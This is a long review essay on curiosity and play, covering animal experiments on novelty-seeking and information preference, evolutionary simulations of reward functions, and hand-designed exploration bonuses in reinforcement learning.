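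An innate drive need not be a drive to learn about the world. A rat put in a T-shaped maze twice will usually choose the arm it did not enter the first time. The rat may be attracted to the new arm, or it may just be avoiding the old one. To distinguish these possibilities, experimenters kept rats behind glass in the stem of the maze, where the rats could see one black arm and one white arm. The experimenters then took the rats out, replaced one arm so that both were the same colour, and let the rats choose. The rats had just seen both colours, so neither should have been more familiar. Almost every rat entered the arm that had changed.

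*Stimulation Drives* nevertheless favours a simpler explanation than curiosity, in which animals need stimulation and changes in it, and any learning is a side effect. Some of the evidence suggests a need that builds up. Monkeys spent two, four or eight hours in an empty, lit box, and the longer they had been shut in, the more often they opened a door to look out. Rats that could control their cage lighting gave themselves nearly the same amount of light every day, as if regulating it.

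Which explanation is right matters little to the dispute with Hull, because both involve a built-in drive that does not depend on hunger, thirst, sex or pain. The drive still interacts with these needs. About twenty studies of hungry or thirsty rats gave inconsistent results, partly because many did not distinguish exploring from moving around. The better-controlled studies suggest that hunger increases curiosity, which would help an animal find food. Fear suppresses curiosity, and monkeys that have just seen a large dog close up will not open the door to look out.

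### Monkeys that pay to find out early

More recent experiments test whether animals want information they cannot use. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let two macaque monkeys choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds later the monkey received a large or a small drink of water, with equal probability whichever target it had chosen. Before the drink, one colour was followed by a shape that revealed how large the drink would be, and the other by a shape chosen at random.

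One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other chose it almost always. The information brought them no extra water, but it might have let them enjoy the same water more, for example by preparing their mouths for it. To test this, the experimenters ran another version in which a second shape always revealed the size of the drink before it arrived. The monkeys could then choose only whether to find out immediately or slightly later, and they still preferred to find out immediately. When the experimenters swapped the colours' meanings, the monkeys changed their choices to match.

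Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded 47 cells that they identified as dopamine neurons. The neurons that responded to a signal that a large drink was coming typically also responded to the target that led to information. The response was stronger in the monkey with the stronger preference. So information seems to contribute to the same teaching signal as water.

These monkeys gave up nothing for the information, but monkeys in a later study did. In *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* (2015), Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin offered monkeys gambles for water, and the monkeys reliably accepted less water to learn the result early. They gave up about 25% of the water, according to the University of Rochester. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, encoded the value of the water and the value of the information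 separately, although the monkeys combined the two when they chose. This partly supports Sutton and Barto's doubt that the brain contains a single master reward signal.

### Other explanations for wanting to know

*To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which humans, monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings preferred to get information early. Pigeons and starlings chose the informative option even when it brought only a fifth as much food. But the review describes several explanations for this preference that do not involve curiosity.

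One explanation revives the idea of secondary reward. A signal that has been paired with large drinks becomes pleasant to see, so the animal may choose the informative option to see this good news, while largely ignoring the bad news. Good news has to count for more in this explanation, because if the animal weighed both kinds in proportion, they would average out and it would have no reason to prefer the informative option. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that their experiment cannot rule this out. The explanation fits pigeons quite well, because they don't seek information that can only bring bad news. It fits rats less well, because they chose the informative option even when no conspicuous signal indicated that food was coming.

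Goldfish are a problem for the same explanation, because they learned how the task worked but showed no preference for information. If learning to like a good-news signal were enough to produce the preference, goldfish should show it too. Ajuwon and colleagues report the suggestion that the species with the preference have evolved a more specialised mechanism for reducing uncertainty.

Another explanation, proposed for starlings, comes from foraging theory. Suppose the informative option brings food on one trial in ten, the other option brings it on five in ten, and the wait is always ten seconds. In the laboratory, where the bird cannot leave, the other option yields five times as much food. In the wild, a bird that learned immediately that no food was coming would look elsewhere, so it would wait only on the one trial in ten that brought food. It would get one meal per ten seconds of waiting,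 compared with one per twenty seconds for the option without information. A bird that rates options this way will choose the informative one even in the laboratory, where it gets less food by doing so.

On this account, starlings choose information because of a way of rating food that worked for their ancestors, not because they have a drive for information. The original version of the account could not explain why rats, unlike starlings, stop choosing information when they must give up a lot to get it. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that several of these mechanisms may operate together, and that the best evidence for curiosity like ours comes from one species, the rhesus macaque.

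The experiments with information are therefore more precise than the early ones with grids and windows, but they are not always better evidence against Hull. In most of them the information is about food or drink, so secondary reward could explain why the animals seek it. That explanation is much less plausible for an animal's interest in a screw eye or a flash of light.

### Bumblebees and wooden balls

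Play raises a similar question and is also hard to recognise. In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) used five criteria from the biologist Gordon Burghardt. The behaviour must have no full function in its immediate setting, must be voluntary or rewarding in itself, and must differ in form from the useful behaviour it resembles. The animal must also repeat it, though not rigidly, and must begin it when relaxed. The last two criteria exclude the pacing of stressed zoo animals.

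In the first experiment, 45 bees could walk from their nest to a feeding area along a clear path. The experimenters placed nine wooden balls that could roll on one side of the path and stuck nine others to the floor on the other side. Over 18 days the bees left the path and rolled balls 910 times. One bee did it 117 times. Bees entered the two areas about equally often before rolling their first ball, but afterwards they made 1,467 visits to the movable balls and 952 to the fixed ones.

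Galpayage Dona and colleagues considered whether rolling the balls served a practical purpose. The bees never extended their tongues or bit the balls, as they would have if they were looking for food. They rolled balls in various directions, including onto the path, so they were probably not tidying up. Males touched the movable balls 528 times but attempted to mate only 16 times in the whole experiment, always with a female bee.

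Another experiment comes closer to testing whether ball rolling is a primary reward. For two days, 42 bees walked to their food through either a blue or a yellow chamber, which the experimenters swapped every 20 minutes. Only one colour of chamber contained balls. When the bees later chose between the two chambers, both empty, they were more likely to choose a colour if it had contained balls. The bees also preferred yellow regardless of the balls, and the evidence for the effect was not overwhelming (p = 0.026). But both chambers had led to the same food for the same length of time, so food could not explain the difference.

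It is harder to establish whether the bees enjoyed rolling the balls. *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, a 2025 review, describes experiments in which bees responded more positively to an ambiguous signal after a surprise reward, an effect that depended on dopamine. Critics have proposed that motivation, rather than emotion, explains such results. Ball rolling can be a reward in the sense needed here whether or not the bees enjoyed it. *Seeking motivation and reward*, a review of the brain systems involved, defines a reward as anything that prompts and reinforces approach, without reference to conscious experience.

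### Brain circuits for novelty and play

If novelty seeking is a separate drive, it may have some brain circuits of its own. Ajuwon and colleagues describe work by Ahmadlou and colleagues, who used light to activate particular neurons in mice. The mice then preferred new objects to food and spent more time investigating other mice. Ogasawara and colleagues found that monkeys learned to move their eyes in whatever way made a new picture appear, although new pictures brought no more reward than familiar ones.

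Both groups traced the behaviour to circuits that include the zona incerta, a small region deep in the brain. When Ogasawara and colleagues temporarily silenced it in monkeys, the animals sought novelty less. Many of the dopamine neurons they recorded did not seem to control this behaviour, which contrasts with what Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka found for information about water. Wanting to see something new and wanting to know how much water is coming may therefore be different drives, though we call both curiosity.

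The best evidence on play comes from rats. Jaak Panksepp and colleagues removed the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, from newborn rats, and the rats still played with each other as juveniles. In 2023 Michael Brecht's group in Berlin found that play depends partly on the periaqueductal gray, a much older region in the midbrain. Rats played less when the researchers blocked activity there.

Rats still play after losing their cortex, which supports much of what they learn. This is stronger evidence that the drive to play is built in than the existence of a brain circuit for play, because learned habits need circuits too. Together with the early experiments, these findings make it very likely that exploration and play are rewarding independently of food.

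### Did play help bears survive?

In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) shows how exploration could be worth the effort with the example of a baby who sees a box of sweets on top of a piece of furniture. Crawling towards the sweets and stretching out an arm will never work. But if the baby forgets them and plays, it may learn over some months to stand, push a chair and climb, which would put the sweets within reach. The example is plausible, but it leaves open whether exploration was worth the effort for any particular animal.

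Robert and Johanna Fagen watched brown bears at Pack Creek in Alaska from 1985 to 1994. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that they worked from a wooden platform 20 feet up in the trees and followed about 30 bears for up to 16 hours a day. *Play behaviour and multi-year juvenile survival in free-ranging brown bears, Ursus arctos* (Fagen and Fagen, 2009) reports that young bears that played more were more likely to survive to independence.

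Cubs that play more might survive more often just because they are healthier. The North American Bear Center's *Why Do Bears Play?* notes that well-fed cubs play more than malnourished ones. Fagen and Fagen found that the association between play and survival did not result solely from the cubs' condition, litter size, the salmon supply or the mother's characteristics.

This helps, but an imperfect measure of health can leave much of the problem in place. Suppose that half of all cubs are healthy, that 80% of healthy cubs and 40% of sickly ones survive, and that play has no effect on survival. If 75% of healthy cubs and 25% of sickly ones are playful, then 70% of playful cubs will survive, compared with 50% of the others. If researchers try to correct for health but misjudge one cub in five, then among the cubs they judge healthy, about 77% of the playful ones will survive, compared with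 63% of the others. The correction removes less than a third of the original difference, although none of it was caused by play.

The bear study is therefore good evidence that playful cubs survive more often, but weaker evidence that play improves their survival. The sample is also small, with a few dozen bears at one creek.

### Meerkats and the missing benefits

Researchers could settle the matter if they could stop some young animals from playing without changing anything else. A meerkat researcher wrote in the magazine Natural History that nobody could stop a wild meerkat from playing, and that attempts with captive mammals had disrupted the animals' lives so much that the results were impossible to interpret.

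*Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)* (Sharpe, 2005) tested particular theories about what play does. Sharpe notes that researchers had proposed more than 30 functions for play in over three decades without establishing why it is adaptive. Meerkats are good subjects because they live in groups, play a great deal and depend on one another.

Young meerkats spend much of their time in play fights, and play uses energy, but studies did not find most of the expected benefits. Play fighting did not affect the meerkats' success in later real fights. Play also did not reduce aggression (Sharpe and Cherry, 2003, *Social play does not reduce aggression in wild meerkats*) or strengthen social cohesion (Sharpe, 2005, *Play does not enhance social cohesion in a cooperative mammal*).

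These results do not strictly contradict the bear results. Fagen and Fagen measured survival without identifying how play might improve it, while Sharpe tested several specific ways play might help and found no evidence for any of them. Play could still help meerkats in a way she did not measure. But practice for fighting was one of the most natural explanations of play fighting, and meerkats were a fair species in which to test it.

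### Exploratory birds in good and bad years

The evidence that exploration affects survival is stronger, though the effect varies. Niels Dingemanse and colleagues caught wild great tits in the Netherlands, measured how quickly each bird explored an unfamiliar room with artificial trees, and released them. Fast and slow explorers differ partly because of their genes, so selection can act on the difference. The researchers then recorded which birds survived and how many of their offspring lived to breed.

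"Fitness consequences of avian personalities in a fluctuating environment" (2004) reports that exploration in great tits was linked to adult survival, but in opposite directions for males and females, and that both directions reversed from one year to another. The reversals coincided with changes in the beech crop, an important winter food that affects how much the birds compete. A tendency that helped a female in one winter could therefore harm her in the next.

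This fits the optimal reward equation, in which only average fitness counts, so a drive to explore can be worth having even if it is harmful in many years. If the years vary enough, selection may also maintain a mixture of fast and slow explorers instead of favouring a single strength of the drive. The study shows that selection acts on exploratory behaviour, but great tits that explore faster also tend to be more aggressive and bold, so they may be less fearful rather than more curious.

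### Three accounts of why animals play

The oldest of the main theories is that play is practice, so a kitten that pounces on leaves will be better at catching mice. In 2001 Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff proposed that play is training for the unexpected. They argued that animals deliberately put themselves off balance or at a disadvantage, and so learn to recover from falls and surprises, both physically and emotionally. Burghardt's surplus resource theory is that play can begin without any benefit when young mammals and birds have spare energy and little to use it on, because their parents feed and protect them. Once play exists, it may later evolve a function.

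The effect of food on play does not distinguish between these theories. Wild meerkats played more when Sharpe and colleagues gave them extra food, and the bumblebees played in a safe arena with unlimited sugar water. Surplus resource theory predicts both results, but so do the other theories, because an animal short of energy should also put off training. Food does help distinguish play from exploration, since hunger seems to increase exploration and reduce play.

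Changes with age and experience are more informative about whether ball rolling is practice for foraging. Female bees rolled balls most at three to seven days old, before most of their foraging, when practice would be useful. Galpayage Dona and colleagues confirmed that age made the difference, since younger bees rolled 11 balls on average and older ones 4 when the balls were new to both groups. But the bees got no faster at rolling with experience. Males do not forage for the colony, yet they rolled each ball for nearly three times as long as females, so their rolling is hard to see as practice for collecting nectar and pollen.

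Young ground squirrels seem to seek out difficulty when they play. *Play behavior and motor development in juvenile Belding's ground squirrels (Spermophilus beldingi)* (2004) reports that the young climbed larger and larger boxes over weeks of play. The practice hypothesis and the training-for-the-unexpected hypothesis both predict this. Surplus resource theory is consistent with it but gives no particular reason why an animal with spare energy would choose harder tasks.

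The meerkat results count most clearly against the practice hypothesis. They are weaker evidence against the training for the unexpected hypothesis, because a fight between rivals is not the kind of surprise it is about. A better test would measure how animals cope with dangers they have never met. *Disruption of social play influences development of caution in juvenile ground squirrels* (2024) comes closer to this, and shows that researchers can interfere with play in at least one species. If disrupting play changes how cautious young squirrels become, then a version of surplus resource theory in which play has no lasting effects is less likely for this species, though a change in caution is not necessarily an improvement.

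Play may not have a single function. *Patterns of object play behaviour and its functional implications*, a 2025 study of free-flying ravens, reports that ravens lose much of their attraction to objects within their first two years, which suggests that object play is a way of exploring. But ravens also exchange objects and use hidden ones to judge other ravens, and one bird's play often sets off another's. The same play may therefore teach a raven about both objects and other ravens.

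### From present benefits to past selection

Even if play clearly helped every species that plays, that would not show that selection built the drive for that benefit. Burghardt's theory describes how a drive that is now useful could have begun without any use, and fieldwork on living animals cannot observe how it began. A lack of benefit in an experiment also doesn't show that a preference evolved without one. A starling that gives up food for useless information gains nothing in the laboratory, but its ancestors may have gained a great deal from the same preference.

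Comparing species can provide indirect evidence about why a drive evolved. If the drive appeared independently in several lineages, it is less likely to have been an accident in all of them. As of 2024, nobody had tested whether invertebrates prefer to get information early. Ajuwon and colleagues propose starting with cuttlefish, whose ancestors separated from ours about 500 million years ago. Cuttlefish live only about two years, so researchers could also track the preference over a whole lifetime. If the drive exists because information helps an animal with later problems, young cuttlefish should want information more than old ones do.

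## Simulations in which reward functions evolve

Simulations let researchers test how an environment affects the reward functions that evolve in it, which they can't do with wild bears or meerkats. They can start a population with almost no likes or dislikes, change one feature of its world, and rerun its history several times. In real animals, a reward function takes many generations to evolve, and only the survivors are left to study.

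*Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) explains why a learning animal must inherit some kind of reward. To learn, the animal needs a method for evaluating the results of its actions. It could learn that method too, but then it would need another one to guide the learning. To avoid an infinite regress, at least one method has to be innate.

### An inherited way to evaluate results

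In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) built an early simulation of this kind. Each creature inherited two neural networks, which are programs that turn input numbers into output numbers through many adjustable connections. One network chose actions. The other served as a reward function by evaluating the results and controlling how the first network changed during the creature's life.

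Batali and Grundy point out that this evaluation was fairly simple. The second network received signals for the creature's health and energy, and those two quantities also determined which creatures died and which reproduced. The network only had to evolve to rate high values as good, not to identify which features of the world mattered.

Batali and Grundy removed this help. Their agents lived in abstract worlds with 16 states and four actions, and nothing marked which part of the state was the agent's body. One world amounts to a row of four switches, where each action flips one. Having two switches on adds 1 to fitness, having three or four on subtracts 1, and having none or one on changes nothing. The agent has to flip a switch at every step, so its best strategy is to alternate between having one and two switches on, which adds an average of 0.5 to fitness per step.

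Some populations evolved evaluations accurate enough for learning to improve fitness. The evaluations also systematically misrepresented the worlds, often in ways that improved behaviour. This fits Samuelson and Swinkels' argument that a useful liking corrects the mistakes an individual tends to make, even if it misstates what things are worth. But learning did not help every population, and the results depended on the details of the world and the agents' networks.

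### A search that found thirst

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, listed thousands of reward functions, simulated many lives with each, and looked for the one with the highest average fitness. They did the outer search of the optimal reward equation by trying every candidate on the list, without populations, parents or mutations.

One of their worlds is a six-by-six grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. One corner always has food and another always has water, but which corners these are differs from life to life. The agent's fitness rises by one for each step on which it is not hungry, and a meal removes hunger for one step. Drinking does not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of one in ten at each step.

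Singh and colleagues compared 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. With the best one, a hungry agent received −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. So the search had produced a built-in dislike of thirst, although fitness depended only on food. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst. The ideal penalty was small, about 0.04 per step. With some other reward functions, the agents were thirsty much less often but drank so much that they had too little time to eat.

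Hull listed thirst as a primary drive because the body needs water. In this simulation, the drive is useful only because thirst interferes with eating.

### The boxes experiment

The best-known simulation from the same group replaces the food and water with two boxes, again in randomly chosen corners. When the experimenters supply food, every closed box contains some. A box that the agent opens stays half-open for one step, then opens fully and the food escapes. To eat, the agent must therefore open a closed box and eat on the next step. An open box closes with a probability of one in ten per step. Each meal adds one to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step.

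The agent starts each life without knowing where the boxes are. It learns with $\gamma = 0.99$, by a method much like the temporal-difference learning the child used to find the fig tree. A reward function here is a list of seven numbers, one for each possible combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. Singh and colleagues compared 54,000 such lists.

They did this under two conditions. In the first, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the second, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so nothing the agent did in that half could raise its fitness directly. This is an extreme version of childhood, when an animal can play but its actions do not yet directly improve its fitness.

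| Situation | Best reward, food throughout | Best reward, food in second half only | Best fitness-based reward, food in second half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, other box not open | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other not open | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
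| Hungry, only one box open | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, neither box open | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The first two lines show that eating brings the most reward under every condition. The best reward functions give more reward for eating while the other box is still open. This favours hurrying back and forth between the boxes, because an agent that does so will often eat from the second box before the first has shut. An agent that waits beside one box will usually eat while the other is closed.

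The third and fourth lines show the reward just after the agent opens a box. When food was always available, the best reward function made this reward positive, at 0.1 or 0.2. When food came late, the reward was −0.01. The last three lines show that a hungry agent received −0.05 at all other times, so opening a box still raised its reward by 0.04.

Suppose the agent never opens a box in the half without food. It gets −0.05 at every step forever, so the discounted sum is −0.05/(1 − 0.99), or −5. If it opens a box once every ten steps, its average reward is −0.046 and the sum is about −4.6. So it learns to open boxes, and the route to each box gains value just as the blue gate did for the child. With the best fitness-based reward, the agent gets −0.01 at every step whatever it does. Every policy is therefore worth −1, so the agent has no lasting reason to go near the boxes.

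When food appears, the agent that has been playing with the boxes already knows where they are and how to open them, so it only has to learn to eat. Its total number of meals rises in nearly a straight line from step 10,000 onwards. The other agent starts slowly because it first has to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

The fitness-based agent also explores for a time, because of its small penalty for hunger. It starts with expectations near zero, and everything it tries turns out slightly worse, so whatever it has not tried looks better. Reward functions with zero in place of this penalty did much worse. The advantage of the best reward function in the second condition therefore came from a lasting preference for boxes, not from exploration as such.

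The result also depended on Singh and colleagues' choices. They included the state of the boxes in the reward function so that it could encourage play with them. They set the rate at which boxes close so that moving between two boxes would work better than waiting at one. Testing even ten values for each of the seven numbers would have meant ten million combinations, so they used their earlier experience with these worlds to choose which values to test. The experiment therefore shows that a reward for handling objects can increase fitness, and that a search will find it if it is among the candidates.

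### A bird that cannot see the worm

The second experiment in the 2010 paper comes closer to curiosity. It uses the same corridors and reappearing worms as Sorg and colleagues' experiment with the short-sighted bird, but this bird can plan as far ahead as it needs to. It cannot see the worm until the two are on the same square.

The bird builds a model of its world by counting what followed each action in each situation. The model does not record which corridors the bird has checked since its last meal, so it keeps predicting food where the bird found it before. A bird with only a fitness-based reward trusts these predictions and gets stuck.

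Singh and colleagues searched for the best mix of a reward for eating and a reward for doing something the bird had not done recently in the same place. If the bird last took the action $c$ steps ago, the second reward is

$$1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

This reward is zero for an action the bird has just taken, 0.5 for one it last took two steps ago and 0.95 for one it last took twenty steps ago. The best mix of rewards gave this one a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147, so the bird earned about six times as much for an action it had not taken for twenty steps as it did for eating.

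Over 10,000 steps, birds with the fitness-based reward ate about one worm on average, because they relied on a bad model. Birds that moved at random ate about 61, and birds with the best mix ate about 409, because they checked the corridors systematically. The eating reward still mattered, because without it a bird standing on a worm would have eaten it only by accident.

Unlike most exploration rewards that engineers use, this one should never fade, because the worm keeps moving. Singh and colleagues expected systematic exploration to help, so they designed a measure of how recently the bird had done something. The search set only the measure's weight. The weight could have come out zero or negative, so its large positive value is evidence that the reward helped. This result does not explain how an animal would come to have such a measure.

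### Populations without a fitness score

In these searches, the experimenters defined fitness and compared the totals. Natural selection happens without anyone doing this. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) simulated a population in which agents lived, bred and died without being given a fitness score.

The agents are discs that push themselves around a flat, walled area and eat by touching food. Eating increases an agent's energy, while movement and the passing of time reduce it. Agents are more likely to die as they age or when their energy is low, and more likely to have a child when their energy is high. Each child has one parent, appears near it and takes 40% of its energy. The child inherits two reward weights, one for eating and one for the force of its own movements, with small random changes. It inherits nothing its parent learned, so it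 has to find out how to move and feed by reinforcement learning.

The weights began close to zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, almost all the weights for food were positive in all five runs, and most exceeded 4. This preference evolved without being programmed in, because agents that happened to have positive weights for food learned to find it, had more energy and left more children.

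Chance is unlikely to explain why the food weight was positive in all five runs. If positive and negative weights were equally likely, this would happen only once in 32 times, and the weights were also large. When Kanagawa and Doya tested mutation without selection, the weights drifted towards all four combinations of positive and negative. The number of runs matters more than the number of agents, because the thousands of agents in each run share ancestors.

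The weight for movement was less consistent. It became slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect if selection favours saving energy. In the other two it became strongly positive, so the agents found movement rewarding in itself, even though it used up energy. Kanagawa and Doya guess that this reward helps newborns, which have little experience to learn from and may not yet have found any food. If moving is rewarding, they will travel far enough to come across some. The same reward could hinder an adult that already knows how to forage.

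They did not test this guess. One test would be to set the movement weight to zero in newborns from those two runs and see whether fewer survived to breed. A split of two runs against three is also roughly what chance would produce if the weight's sign had little effect on selection.

Another of their experiments somewhat weakens the guess that a love of movement helps newborns. The food was concentrated in one area, which moved to the next corner after the agents had eaten 1,000 items. The movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs, even though exploration should be useful when food moves. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that learning mattered more in this world and favoured rewards that saved energy. The guess could still be right, but a love of movement does not always appear where exploring looks most valuable.

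### Easy worlds and liking poison

Reward weights evolved very little when food was easy to find. In a smaller area with the same food supply, the food weight became only slightly positive and the movement weight showed no clear tendency. When all the food lay around the centre, almost nothing evolved. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to weak selection, since even agents with poor rewards could feed themselves. Another possible reason is that agents in the small area lived about 19 times as long as those in the standard one, so the same ten million steps probably contained far fewer generations.

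A world could also be too harsh. When Kanagawa and Doya doubled the energy cost of movement, all ten test populations died out within about a million steps. They chose costs somewhat below the level at which populations began to disappear. Although they didn't score the agents, they still had to find a world in which selection was strong enough to matter and mild enough to leave survivors.

The most surprising results came from worlds with a second kind of food. When this food was poor in nutrients, its reward weight ended anywhere from clearly negative to positive, although eating it always gave some energy. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that disliking poor food helps agents concentrate on better food. When the second food was poisonous and drained energy, most runs still ended with a positive weight for it. The populations survived because the agents liked normal food more.

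In these simulated worlds, selection reliably fixed the reward that mattered most and left the others to vary, even when they were harmful. That an animal evolved to like something is therefore weak evidence that it was good for the animal's ancestors.

### Fear and company

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) added predators that eat the other agents. Prey and predators each inherited four reward weights, for eating, moving, seeing prey nearby and seeing a predator nearby. A negative weight for seeing a predator works like fear, since the agent learns to avoid seeing one.

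This fear became the more common response among prey in three of five runs. In the other two, most prey liked the sight of predators but also strongly liked each other's company. Kanagawa and Doya propose that living in groups had reduced each animal's need to flee. Both solutions evolved in one run, where the prey split into two lineages after about five million steps. One lineage gathered in larger groups, while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. The fearful lineage was the larger by the end.

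When Kanagawa and Doya gave predators wider mouths, which made prey easier to catch, the prey evolved a stronger dislike of predators and a stronger liking for company. The predators with the widest mouths often evolved a negative weight for eating. This may have kept them from exhausting their prey, since in one run predators with a strong appetite died out soon after the number of prey suddenly fell.

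In a further experiment, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pits. An agent that fell into one lost ten units of energy, as much as it gained from ten items of food. Yet the weight for seeing a pit became positive in all five surviving runs. Some agents fell in three or four times and lived. Food also tended to accumulate around the pits, so agents that approached them ate better.

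Samuelson and Swinkels' comparison of snakes and mushrooms predicts part of this result, because agents could survive a fall and learn from it. But the experiment does not isolate that cause. The pits were less deadly than predators, and they also stayed still, never multiplied and had food beside them. Any of these differences could explain the lack of fear.

The prey's weight for movement was positive in all five standard runs and largely positive in the world with pits, so chance is a less likely explanation for the preference for movement in the 2024 study. These results do not show whether the benefit comes from exploring or from something simpler, such as touching more food by covering more ground.

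Some of these comparisons include only populations that survived. In the world with the most food, predators became more numerous and the system was so unstable that Kanagawa and Doya used only 5 of 13 runs. Most prey in those five runs liked the sight of predators, but the populations that died out might have evolved differently.

### Rewards that change with a mother's experience

Random mutation revises reward functions slowly. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) tried a faster method in a three-dimensional world of plants and simulated animals called Ents. Bailey chose the Ents' starting rewards by hand, including 0.3 for food, 1 for each offspring, −1 for dying early and 0.3 for picking up a coin, which had no use.

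Each Ent inherits its mother's reward weights and a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by a given age. When an Ent becomes a mother, the program compares the reward she has collected with that record. Her offspring's weight for coins goes up a little if she has had more coin reward than expected, and down if she has had less. The penalty for pain is the only weight that stays fixed.

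Under this rule, a mother who collects too many coins has offspring that value coins more, and some family lines moved in that direction at first. But Ents that spend their time on coins eat and mate less, so they have fewer offspring. Most of the next generation comes from mothers who collected fewer coins than expected, so the average weight on coins falls.

Bailey tested this by steadily increasing the supply of coins. With fixed rewards, none of 80 populations survived, even when the Ents could keep learning or their bodies could evolve. They collected more and more coins until they starved or stopped reproducing. When the rewards could change, 18 of 22 populations survived, and the weight for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03. The fixed-reward Ents could have earned more reward by ignoring some coins and living longer, but they died out before discovering this.

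The weights also rose when that was useful. Bailey turned the coins into "vitamins" that gave energy and made reproduction more likely, and their weight climbed to its maximum of 1, even when the Ents had never seen a vitamin before and started with a weight of almost zero. But strong poison killed all 12 populations before their rewards could adjust. When the coin supply rose quickly, letting bodies evolve alongside the rewards made matters worse, and all 12 populations died out in that case too.

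This simulation models how animals got their drives less directly than Kanagawa and Doya's work does. In it, a mother's experience changes what her offspring inherit, which is not how genetic mutation works. All the Ents also share one learned policy, so an individual does not act on its own reward weights alone. Bailey describes the process as a kind of majority vote. The Ents were also rewarded from the start for each offspring, and reproduction is one of the ingredients of fitness.

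### What each simulation left free to evolve

A simulation can only produce drives that its reward function can express, so the range of reward functions it could evolve matters as much as the result.

| Simulation | What could change | What determined which rewards spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ackley and Littman | A network with inputs for health and energy | Birth and death |
| Boxes, Singh and colleagues | Seven numbers for hunger and the state of two boxes | Food eaten |
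| Hidden worm, Singh and colleagues | Two weights, for eating and for actions not taken recently | Worms eaten |
| Food and movement, Kanagawa and Doya | Two weights, for eating and for movement | Birth and death |
| Prey and predators, Kanagawa and Doya | Four weights, for eating, movement and the sight of prey and predators | Birth and death |
| Ents, Bailey | Six weights with hand-chosen starting values | Births, and each mother's experience |

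None of these simulations produced a general curiosity drive from survival alone, and most could not have. In the worlds where selection came only from birth and death, the reward functions had no term for novelty, surprise or learning. The closest was a reward for movement, which an agent can get by going in circles. The reward for half-open boxes was just as narrow, since the same agent would get no reward for investigating a lever. Only the worm experiment included a reward for something like novelty, but the experimenters supplied both the measure of novelty and the fitness score.

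Research from 2026 is related to this question but does not settle it. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses evolution to adjust the balance between intrinsic and task rewards during training. This is relevant to Kanagawa and Doya's suspicion that a reward that helps newborns may hinder adults, but it does not address where intrinsic rewards come from. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, assumes that evolution must have led to some kind of intrinsic preferences and discusses features, such as limited energy, that researchers could add to artificial worlds to help such preferences develop.

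A more convincing simulation would give each agent a memory and let its reward function draw on many signals, including how familiar a place is, how wrong the agent's last prediction was, and many irrelevant ones. Only births and deaths would determine which signals became rewarding. Researchers would then move the survivors to a world with unfamiliar objects and see whether they investigated them. Computing time may be one obstacle. A single run that evolved two weights took Kanagawa and Doya 10 to 12 hours on a powerful graphics processor, and the runs with prey and predators took about 40 hours. Each added signal also gives evolution more combinations to try, and the experiments with poison suggest that weights with little effect on survival would drift.

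## Experiments with hand-written rewards for exploration

None of the simulations in the previous section produced a general curiosity drive from births and deaths alone. Engineers who want a curious agent usually write a reward for exploration by hand instead of evolving one.

### Why rare rewards teach so little

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and success takes ten correct choices in a row, each from four options. An agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in a million attempts. Until its first success, temporal-difference learning can't improve its choices, because every reward and every value is 0, so every error is 0 too.

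The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of this problem. To score any points, a player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down again, jump to avoid an enemy, climb another ladder and take a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN, a learning system that explored only by sometimes acting at random, still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

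Designers could reward partial progress instead, but such rewards can mislead the agent. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) gives the example of a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine. If the robot is rewarded for getting closer to the machine, it may end up in a dead end or knock over furniture to get there. A reward for exploring avoids this problem because the designer doesn't need to know where the goal is.

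### Five formulas

An exploration bonus is an extra reward that the agent calculates for itself at each step. The agent then learns from the sum

$$\text{task reward} + w \times \text{bonus}$$

where $w$ is a weight that the designer sets.

The simplest bonus depends on $N(s)$, the number of times the agent has been in state $s$:

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

A bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits, is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. A bonus that shrinks as fast as $1/N$ can fade before the agent has learned enough. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus that shrinks this fast can guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

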